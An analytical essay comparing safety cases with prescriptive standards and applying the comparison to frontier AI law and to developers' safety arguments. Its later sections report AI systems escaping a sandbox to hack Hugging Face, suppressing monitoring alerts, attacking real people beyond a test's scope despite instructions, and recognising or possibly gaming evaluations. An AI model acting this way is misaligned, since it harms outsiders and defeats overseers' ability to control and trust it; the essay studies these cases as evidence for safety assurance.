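*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, cites work by the software engineer Alan Wassyng and colleagues for the view that, rather than put the effort into safety cases, industries should develop and follow highly prescriptive standards of their own, with stronger review and inspection, as in civil engineering. An engineer who designs a road bridge can look up the required strength of a beam in a code, and a second engineer can repeat the calculation, so neither has to argue from first principles that the bridge will stand.

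A specific rule might well have saved XV230. If the ministry had required a fire suppression system in every compartment where fuel could reach a hot pipe, an inspector would have had to look inside the compartment and would have found no such system. That check would have taken much less skill than finding the weak point in a long safety case.

But the rule has to exist and apply to old aircraft. One problem Haddon-Cave lists with ageing aircraft is that they were designed to standards nobody would accept today, so complying with the rules of the time is not enough. Rules can also be wrong. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) criticises an apparently sensible regulation as counter-productive, because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have been much more effective. Zotov prefers a safety case because an operator can adapt it to the particular installation.

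Wassyng's approach should work best for hazards that engineers already understand, such as fuel near hot pipes. It would probably have helped less with the Boeing 777's accelerometer fault, which the specification did not cover. The Military Aviation Authority similarly argues that airlines manage without a single safety case for the whole operation because they fly in a stable and well-understood setting, whereas military aircraft do many different and often dangerous jobs.

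### The North Sea after 1992

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992. Zotov says that major accidents kept happening in the North Sea until then and have since stopped. That is encouraging if true, but disasters are so rare that luck may partly explain the record.

The calculation below assumes that safety cases made no difference and that disasters happen independently at a constant average rate. The two rates are hypothetical.

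```
Chance of no disaster in the 29 years from 1992 to 2021

If the average is one in 10 years:  exp(−29/10) ≈ 6%
If the average is one in 25 years:  exp(−29/25) ≈ 31%
```

Going 29 years without a disaster would be fairly good evidence of improvement if disasters used to happen once a decade, but weak evidence if they happened once in 25 years. The answer also depends on what counts as a disaster. In 2009 a helicopter returning from a North Sea platform crashed and killed all 16 people on board, and a safety case for the platform might not have been able to prevent the crash.

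Even if the industry did become safer, safety cases may not be the reason, because several other things changed at about the same time. Every operator had seen from Piper Alpha what an explosion could do. The government required emergency shut-off valves on offshore pipelines in 1989, which is a prescriptive rule, and transferred offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991. Accident counts cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effect of the valves or the new regulator. Gas leaks would be a better measure because they are more common, and a researcher could check whether they fell faster on platforms with better safety cases. Someone who did not know which platforms had leaked would still have to judge which safety cases were better.

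### What researchers have tested

Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and warn that the safety case community risks a crisis of legitimacy. They have little to gain from this criticism because they work at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety arguments took place.

The main study Habli and colleagues found is by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), who reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners. They identified seven claims that people make for safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, improve the allocation of responsibility and offer an efficient route to certification. Another claim, that safety cases succeed where they are suitable, would be hard to disprove. Many practitioners are positive about safety cases, but people who have worked for months on one aren't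 the best judges of whether the work was worthwhile. Habli and colleagues also dismiss published accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

Graydon (2020) turned the general claims into testable hypotheses that one form of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. For example, one could predict that reviewers find more mistakes in a safety case than in DO-178C compliance records. To test this, a researcher could plant ten mistakes in both versions of the documents for an aircraft's brakes, such as a reference to a safety device that does not exist, give each version to 20 reviewers and count the mistakes they find.

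Habli and colleagues would want more than the count. Graydon's pattern leaves out the type of system and the setting, and a result for brakes might not hold for a reactor. It also doesn't explain why one method works better. They would rather compare rival explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour, including unfavourable ones. Perhaps writing the argument makes engineers understand their system better, in which case software that writes it for them would remove much of the benefit. Or perhaps it mostly uses money that would have paid for more testing. Researchers could learn much about this by watching engineers at work, which would be much cheaper than paying two teams to build the same system.

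Similarly, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any of the proposed techniques for calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offer an example with a plausible-looking answer, and seldom run a controlled experiment or check the technique against past projects.

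There is also little evidence that prescriptive standards make systems safer, for many of the same reasons. Serious accidents are rare, companies keep their records confidential, and many of the published results come from people with a stake in the method.

One advantage of prescribed techniques is that researchers can count the faults each technique finds, as the SHOLIS team did with its proofs. Such a count helps another company judge whether the technique is worth the cost, although it doesn't show that the ship was safer. A team writing a safety case could keep a similar record of each hazard it discovered while writing the argument, whether anyone already knew about it, and what the engineers changed as a result.

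## Do current frontier AI rules mandate techniques, procedures or outcomes?

Current frontier AI rules mostly mandate procedures. The European Union, California and New York require developers of the most capable models to plan how they will manage severe risks, follow the plan and report serious incidents. A few clauses specify techniques, mainly for computer security. None of these laws sets a test result that a model must achieve before release. Legislators had hardly any better evidence about which kind of rule works than the Ministry of Defence had when it wrote and withdrew Def Stan 00-55.

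Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but since June 2026 the US government has restricted access to several models, using criteria it has not published.

### The main clauses, by type of rule

The main EU provision is *Article 55* of the AI Act, which applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how a developer can comply. California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

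| Type of rule | Clause | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Code, Appendix 4 | Use named security measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | The Commission's AI Office |
| Prescriptive | Code, Measure 9.3 | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and national authorities |
| Prescriptive | SB 53, incident reports | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | California's emergency services office and attorney general |
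| Prescriptive | RAISE Act, incident reports | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | New York's financial services department and attorney general |
| Partly prescriptive | AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing | AI Office |
| Management-based | AI Act, Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | AI Office |
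| Management-based | Code, Commitments 1 and 4 | Write a safety framework, define acceptable risk and proceed only if the model's risks are acceptable | AI Office |
| Management-based | SB 53 and RAISE Act, frameworks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The state authorities above |
| Goal-based | AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Provide adequate cybersecurity | AI Office |
| Goal-based | Code, Measure 7.2 | Justify in writing why the model's risks are acceptable | AI Office |
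| Performance-based | None | – | – |

The most precise requirements are deadlines for reporting rather than requirements for the model. The Ministry of Defence's current standards similarly set stricter requirements for paperwork than for engineering.

### What the EU's Code adds

Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks without stating how much mitigation is enough. The Code does not set a limit either, but it describes a procedure by which the developer sets one:

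1. The developer identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control over the model, large cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. It defines tiers of risk according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
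4. It decides, with a safety margin, whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must restrict the model or add protections and then repeat the assessment.
5. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision.

Step 4 allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, as an outcome rule would, but it lets the developer define "acceptable".

The written justification resembles a safety case. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. Such a list might have helped the Nimrod team, who relied on 30 years of safe flying after the aircraft and its use had changed. The Code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow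 for the extra uncertainty.

Other parts of the Code are as specific as an old defence standard. The developer must encrypt stored models with at least 256-bit security, give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. For security, the Code pairs each objective with a measure. For example, the developer must run a model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to reduce the risk that the model copies itself out of the company's control. A developer may substitute another measure if it explains how that measure achieves the objective.

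Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a sandbox during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer in that position has complied with a rule that requires a sandbox, but not with one that requires the model to stay inside it.

The Code repeatedly sets the "state of the art" as its standard, which it defines as going beyond the practices that developers already accept as best. This requirement rises as research advances, so it doesn't preserve old techniques. But it is also harder to interpret, because a small developer can look up what 256-bit encryption means but has to work out for itself what currently counts as the state of the art in testing for deception.

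CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's list of signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can now demand information, access to a model or a recall.

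### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product law has often stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. In a document from the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that it asks one or more of the three European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat its product as complying with the law.

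Under the AI Act, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply only with the duties the standard covers. It may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way. The Ministry of Defence treats approved civil standards in much the same way under the current 00-055.

The first standard for the AI Act, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), sets requirements for a company's quality management system. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to the models covered by Article 55.

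A frontier developer therefore has no harmonised standard to follow and gets no presumption of conformity. It can rely on the Code until a standard appears, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

The standards have also been late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the delay as one reason why complying with the rules on high-risk systems has been a heavier burden than expected. It postponed those rules. The Ministry of Defence's software guidance was also late after 2005, but the EU has at least postponed the duties too.

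### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, focuses on disclosure. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists SB 53's main elements as published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

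SB 53 requires developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a report when they release it. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework that describes how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests models against them, chooses protections and secures unreleased models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

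California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including violations of the developer's own framework. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

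California's governor called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Hochul's announcement of the first signing listed a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

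New York will also set up an office in its financial services department to administer the law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this office can accept federal rules in place of the state's requirements for incident reports. A permanent office could help New York judge whether a framework is good. The attorney general's lawyers in California are used to proving that a company broke a promise, which takes less technical knowledge than judging a framework.

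### What if a developer faithfully follows a weak framework?

Suppose a developer's framework treats the risk of cyber attacks as unacceptable only if a model can break into a well-defended company network in at least nine out of ten attempts. The developer's next model succeeds in eight, and the developer publishes the framework and the result and releases the model.

The developer has probably complied with SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) summarises the main duty on large developers as drafting and implementing protocols to manage catastrophic risk. The law requires the company to describe its thresholds, but does not set them. A more cautious rival might promise not to release a model that succeeds in three or more attempts out of ten, and then release one that succeeds in four. The rival could be fined even though its model is less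 dangerous than the developer's. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep its promises modest.

Publication is the main safeguard. Researchers, customers and journalists can compare the two frameworks and ask why one company tolerates three times as much success. Employees who think the threshold is reckless have some protection if they speak out, and the company must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These measures put pressure on the company but do not prevent the release.

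The AI Office has better grounds to object. Under the Code, the developer must justify its threshold, keep the framework up to the state of the art and include a safety margin. Eight out of ten leaves little margin below nine. Article 55's duty to mitigate risks also applies whatever the framework permits. But the AI Office needs its own view of how much risk is acceptable before it can reject the developer's view.

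The AI Office may also have to object after the model's release. The developer has to submit its report only by the time the model goes on the market, and can submit the full version up to 15 business days later if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. Under Def Stan 00-56, by contrast, the contractor and the ministry had to agree that the evidence was sufficient.

### Computing power as a fixed proxy for risk

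Because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, legislators have used the computing power used in training to decide which models their rules cover. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Below that level, a developer normally has only the lighter duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy.

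A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of model parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

```
Operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens:  0.9 × 10^25
100 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens:  1.2 × 10^25
1 trillion parameters,  17 trillion tokens:  1.0 × 10^26
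```

The first model falls just below the EU's threshold and the second just above it, though a user might not notice much difference between them. The third just exceeds California's threshold.

A limit on training compute is practical because a developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed it, and a regulator can check the calculation without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. But compute is an input to the model and, unlike an integrity level, doesn't measure the harm the model could do. A recital in the AI Act accordingly calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability.

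The approximation gets worse as methods improve. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) gives three examples: efficiency gains, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a dangerous ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁴ in 2029, half the EU's threshold.

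In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's amendment identifies large developers by revenue instead of computing power. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of a framework, but it creates a different gap, because a well-funded start-up with few customers could train an extremely capable model and also be exempt.

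### Federal approval without published criteria

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order does not create compulsory licensing and could not lawfully have done so without authority from Congress.

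The government already had authority over exports, and on 12 June the Commerce Department used it to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic presumably could not check every user's nationality, so the ban closed the model to Americans as well. The models returned on 1 July.

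OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company did so under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Think tanks on the left and right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the programme was involuntary approval from the start, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The charge is persuasive because, although no law obliges a developer to submit its model, a developer that refuses now knows that the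 government can use export controls to remove a product within days.

Critics disagree about the government's motives. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the action against Anthropic to security fears, while Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests it had more to do with a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Outsiders would find this easier to settle if the government had published a standard to compare the decision with.

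The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

A developer can plan for some of this by allowing 30 days before each launch, preparing secure access for government testers and lining up a first group of vetted customers. It can also run its own cybersecurity tests, since the order is about cybersecurity. But unless officials have told it privately, it does not know what result would lead to a restriction, how long the restriction would last or what evidence would get it lifted. Established developers may have seen the framework, but new companies, investors and customers who build products on a model probably have not.

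Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the federal approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, and says it has created major uncertainty. This is worse for planning than any of the software standards discussed so far, because even a supplier working to a goal-based standard knows what it has to achieve.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping some things secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry officials. It could still publish who makes the decision, how long a review can last, which abilities it tests and how a company can appeal.

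### A ban by listed traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Under a ban of this kind, a developer cannot use a safety case to justify releasing a model with a prohibited trait, because having the trait is enough to break the law. The EU's Code, by contrast, lets a developer release a model with a dangerous ability if it can justify the protections around it. A ban removes the problem of the weak framework, because the developer no longer decides how much risk to accept.

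Enforcement would depend on testing for each trait. If the list included a model's ability to copy itself onto another computer without permission, one successful attempt would prove that the model had the trait. Even a hundred failed attempts would be much weaker evidence that it didn't, since the testers might have given the model poor tools or the model might have hidden its ability.

Legislators would also have to choose the traits carefully. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, the list would prevent future products and also require developers to withdraw those already in use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

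### Suing after the event

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, about 700 AI agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

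OpenAI replied that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. This reply may show that the problem is hard, but it also suggests that OpenAI knew about the danger.

California bases its case on two broad laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Both work as liability rules, letting the state act when a company causes harm even if it followed its own plan. They do not tell a developer how to isolate a test. Florida had already sued OpenAI over different alleged harms, including the marketing of ChatGPT to children, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

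SB 53 fits the attack poorly. It counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported injuries from this attack. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code is broader and sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not it hurts anyone.

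California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. If it counted every customer OpenAI misled, the total could be enormous. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The state's request for court orders may matter more than the money. A judge who orders OpenAI to stop endangering the public will probably have to specify what the company must do, such as how to isolate its tests or who must watch them. So a lawsuit under a very general rule could end with prescriptive requirements for one company.

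The case may also discourage disclosure, because the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Another developer with a similar problem might now publish less, which would weaken laws that rely on companies to describe their own risks. To reduce fear of disclosure, the EU's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

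## Can an AI developer demonstrate that a frontier model is safe?

A developer can argue plausibly that a frontier model is unlikely to cause one particular disaster, but nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that it is safe in general. The best public arguments rely heavily on tests, and some models now detect when they are being tested, which may change how they behave. Outside reviewers have had much better access to two leading developers since October 2026, but only at the developers' invitation.

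### The 2024 proposal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the Ministry of Defence's idea of a safety case to AI. It proposes that a developer write one before a major decision, such as releasing a model. An independent reviewer would check it, and then the company's board or a regulator would decide. Anyone reading the safety case should assume that the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

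Buhl and colleagues propose dividing a safety case into four parts. The examples come from their sketch, and they do not claim it would be good enough for a real model.

| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, its users and the conditions under which the case holds | A model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free account, while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff |
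| Objective | What counts as safe enough | Less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Argument | Why the model meets the objective | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Support for each claim in the argument | Test results, expert consultations and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave |

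Testing alone could never show that a model meets that objective. Under the rule for failure-free tests, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to claim this with 95% confidence. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on an argument that divides the risk into smaller claims that somebody can check.

A safety case also has to justify the developer's safety framework. The hypothetical company whose framework tolerates a model that breaks into eight networks out of ten would have to explain why eight is safe, not just report that the model stayed below its limit of nine.

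Buhl and colleagues concede that methods for writing safety cases are immature and that developers and regulators still have to build the capacity to review them. They also accept that nobody knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models.

### One argument, premise by premise

Suppose a developer must address the risk that its new chatbot will help an amateur make a biological weapon. The simplest defence is an "inability argument", in which the developer argues that the model cannot give serious help, so releasing it is acceptable as far as this harm is concerned. The hypothetical version below depends on six premises. The "red line" is the level of ability at which the developer would consider the help serious.

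| Premise | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has found every important way the model could help | A risk study that outside experts have checked | The experts considered written instructions but not troubleshooting |
| 2. A model below the red line cannot give serious help | Expert judgement about which steps stop amateurs | Amateurs get stuck at a different step |
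| 3. The tests show that the model is below the red line | A trial in which amateurs attempt a harmless substitute task | The trial is too small, or the substitute is unlike the real task |
| 4. The model did its best in the tests | Repeated attempts with different prompts, tools and extra training | The model held back, or the testers gave it poor tools |
| 5. The model will not become more capable in use | A safety margin for better tools and prompts | Users combine it with another model that supplies what it lacks |
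| 6. The remaining risk is acceptable | A stated limit on risk | Nobody outside the company agreed to the limit |

The third premise looks like the easiest to test. Suppose 200 amateurs attempt the substitute task, half of them with the model's help.

```
Succeed without the model:   5 of 100
Succeed with the model:      8 of 100
Difference:                  3 percentage points
Approximate 95% range:       −4 to +10 points
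```

The developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But the result is also compatible with a 10-point increase, which would triple an amateur's chance of success from 5% to 15%. Failing to detect serious help does not rule it out, and a developer that wants to rule it out needs a bigger trial.

The fifth premise has a time limit. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and must write a new safety case once that margin is used up. It is currently hard to estimate how large the margin should be. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

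Doubts about the premises also add up. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 74% confident in all six together. The figure could be from 70% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap. This argument covers only one harm, so the developer needs separate arguments for cyber attacks, loss of control and anything else on its list.

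An inability argument stops working once the model becomes able to help. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then argue that its safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. The second argument depends on what the model tends to do, which is harder to test than what it can do.

### What the York researchers found missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), at the University of York, think AI safety researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reviews the safety case proposals and sketches that had appeared since 2024, including the one by Buhl and colleagues.

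Their main complaint is that these safety cases start too late. In most of them, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their products, but they expect an aircraft to be safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. An AI developer makes similar decisions when it chooses training data, a training method, and whether to use a design whose reasoning people can read, but a safety case that begins after training cannot influence them.

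Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Some AI researchers limit their analysis to catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This leaves unclear what a developer should do about a flaw that has so far caused only minor trouble. A safety engineer would record it in a hazard log and track it.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this criticism. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company had already described milder forms of both. One model, for instance, had called price-fixing unethical and then justified doing it in a simulated business. An analysis restricted to catastrophes could easily have left out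 this incident because it caused no deaths.

A third problem is missing reasoning. Feakins and colleagues cite a diagram in which test results directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack, with no explanation of why the results are enough. The Military Aviation Authority had the same complaint about safety cases for aircraft.

Their own example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. It considers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the developer must describe and support its controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the reasoning might go like this:

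1. The training data includes relevant science, and there is too much data to remove all of it.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, but this sometimes fails.
3. A further round of training, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers, reduces the number of failures.
4. A named person decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and records why.

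This would give a reviewer much more to question than a set of test scores, but the reviewer still could not tell how far each step reduces the risk. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a thicker beam will carry, but nobody can calculate how much safer a round of training will make a model. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods, including formal methods, will probably be hard to apply to large neural networks. They also note that AI has no established industry standards from which a developer could derive detailed safety requirements, and they want researchers to work on this.

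Feakins and colleagues are less convincing on extreme risks. Engineers normally weigh a harm's probability against its severity, but if the harm is the end of civilisation, even a negligible probability looks unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but that test applies only to tolerable risks, and the dispute is about whether this one is tolerable.

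Part of the disagreement is over how to read the ministry's 1997 standards. An AI paper by Bowen and others, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, objects to safety cases because, it says, the standards require evaluators only to "confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable and point to the ministry's requirements for managing equipment throughout its life. Even so, Bowen's description fits a safety case that a developer writes once, just before release, which is the practice the York researchers criticise.

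### What developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's risks, the tests they ran and the protections they added. It contains much of the evidence that a safety case needs. But the argument that the model is safe enough is mostly implicit, so readers have to work out how the results support it.

Anthropic's risk reports come closer to demonstrating safety. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an argument about misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company's analysis of threats is sufficient. The report lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review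 by Claude, the company's own model.

That is recognisably a structured argument with evidence. Unlike Buhl and colleagues' proposal, which makes the case for one release, it covers a group of models, some of them unreleased. It also states its claims in words such as "low" and "unlikely", so two readers could agree with a claim and still disagree about the risk.

The third claim shows why the structure is useful. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four lesser claims, which it rates only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and the company's alignment tests. Together, these can justify the stronger claim if they are independent. But a model that recognises tests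 could undermine both the alignment tests and the favourable experience with earlier models. Engineers who combined separately written versions of a program had the same problem, because the versions shared weaknesses.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one of these arguments, the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its models could automate research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

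METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported it. So the model was probably safe in this respect, although its developer had not shown that it was. The difference between being safe and being shown to be safe also caused trouble with the Chinooks.

The August report produced a different disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two informed groups could read the evidence differently under this threshold, although a threshold is supposed to settle such questions in advance.

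### Models that recognise tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could attack computer systems. It found that some had gone beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

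UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the incident is weak evidence of how often the released product, with its filters on, would do the same. It is more relevant to the claim that a model will not use its abilities to cause harm.

The institute's researchers then rebuilt the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They gradually added evidence to the model's notes that its target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but it still attacked when they let it carry on with the task. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

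A developer therefore can't rely on a model's answers to questions as evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task. Most of the other models in this experiment showed the same discrepancy between answers and behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, while two later Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

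A model that suspects it is in an alignment test may behave unusually well, or it may behave worse than it would in reality because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even then, since Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated.

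A score of zero can also mislead about why a model is safe. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm. The next two OpenAI models in the study, which were more capable, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. In a safety case, the evidence for GPT-5.5 supported an argument that the model was unable to attack, not that it was well behaved.

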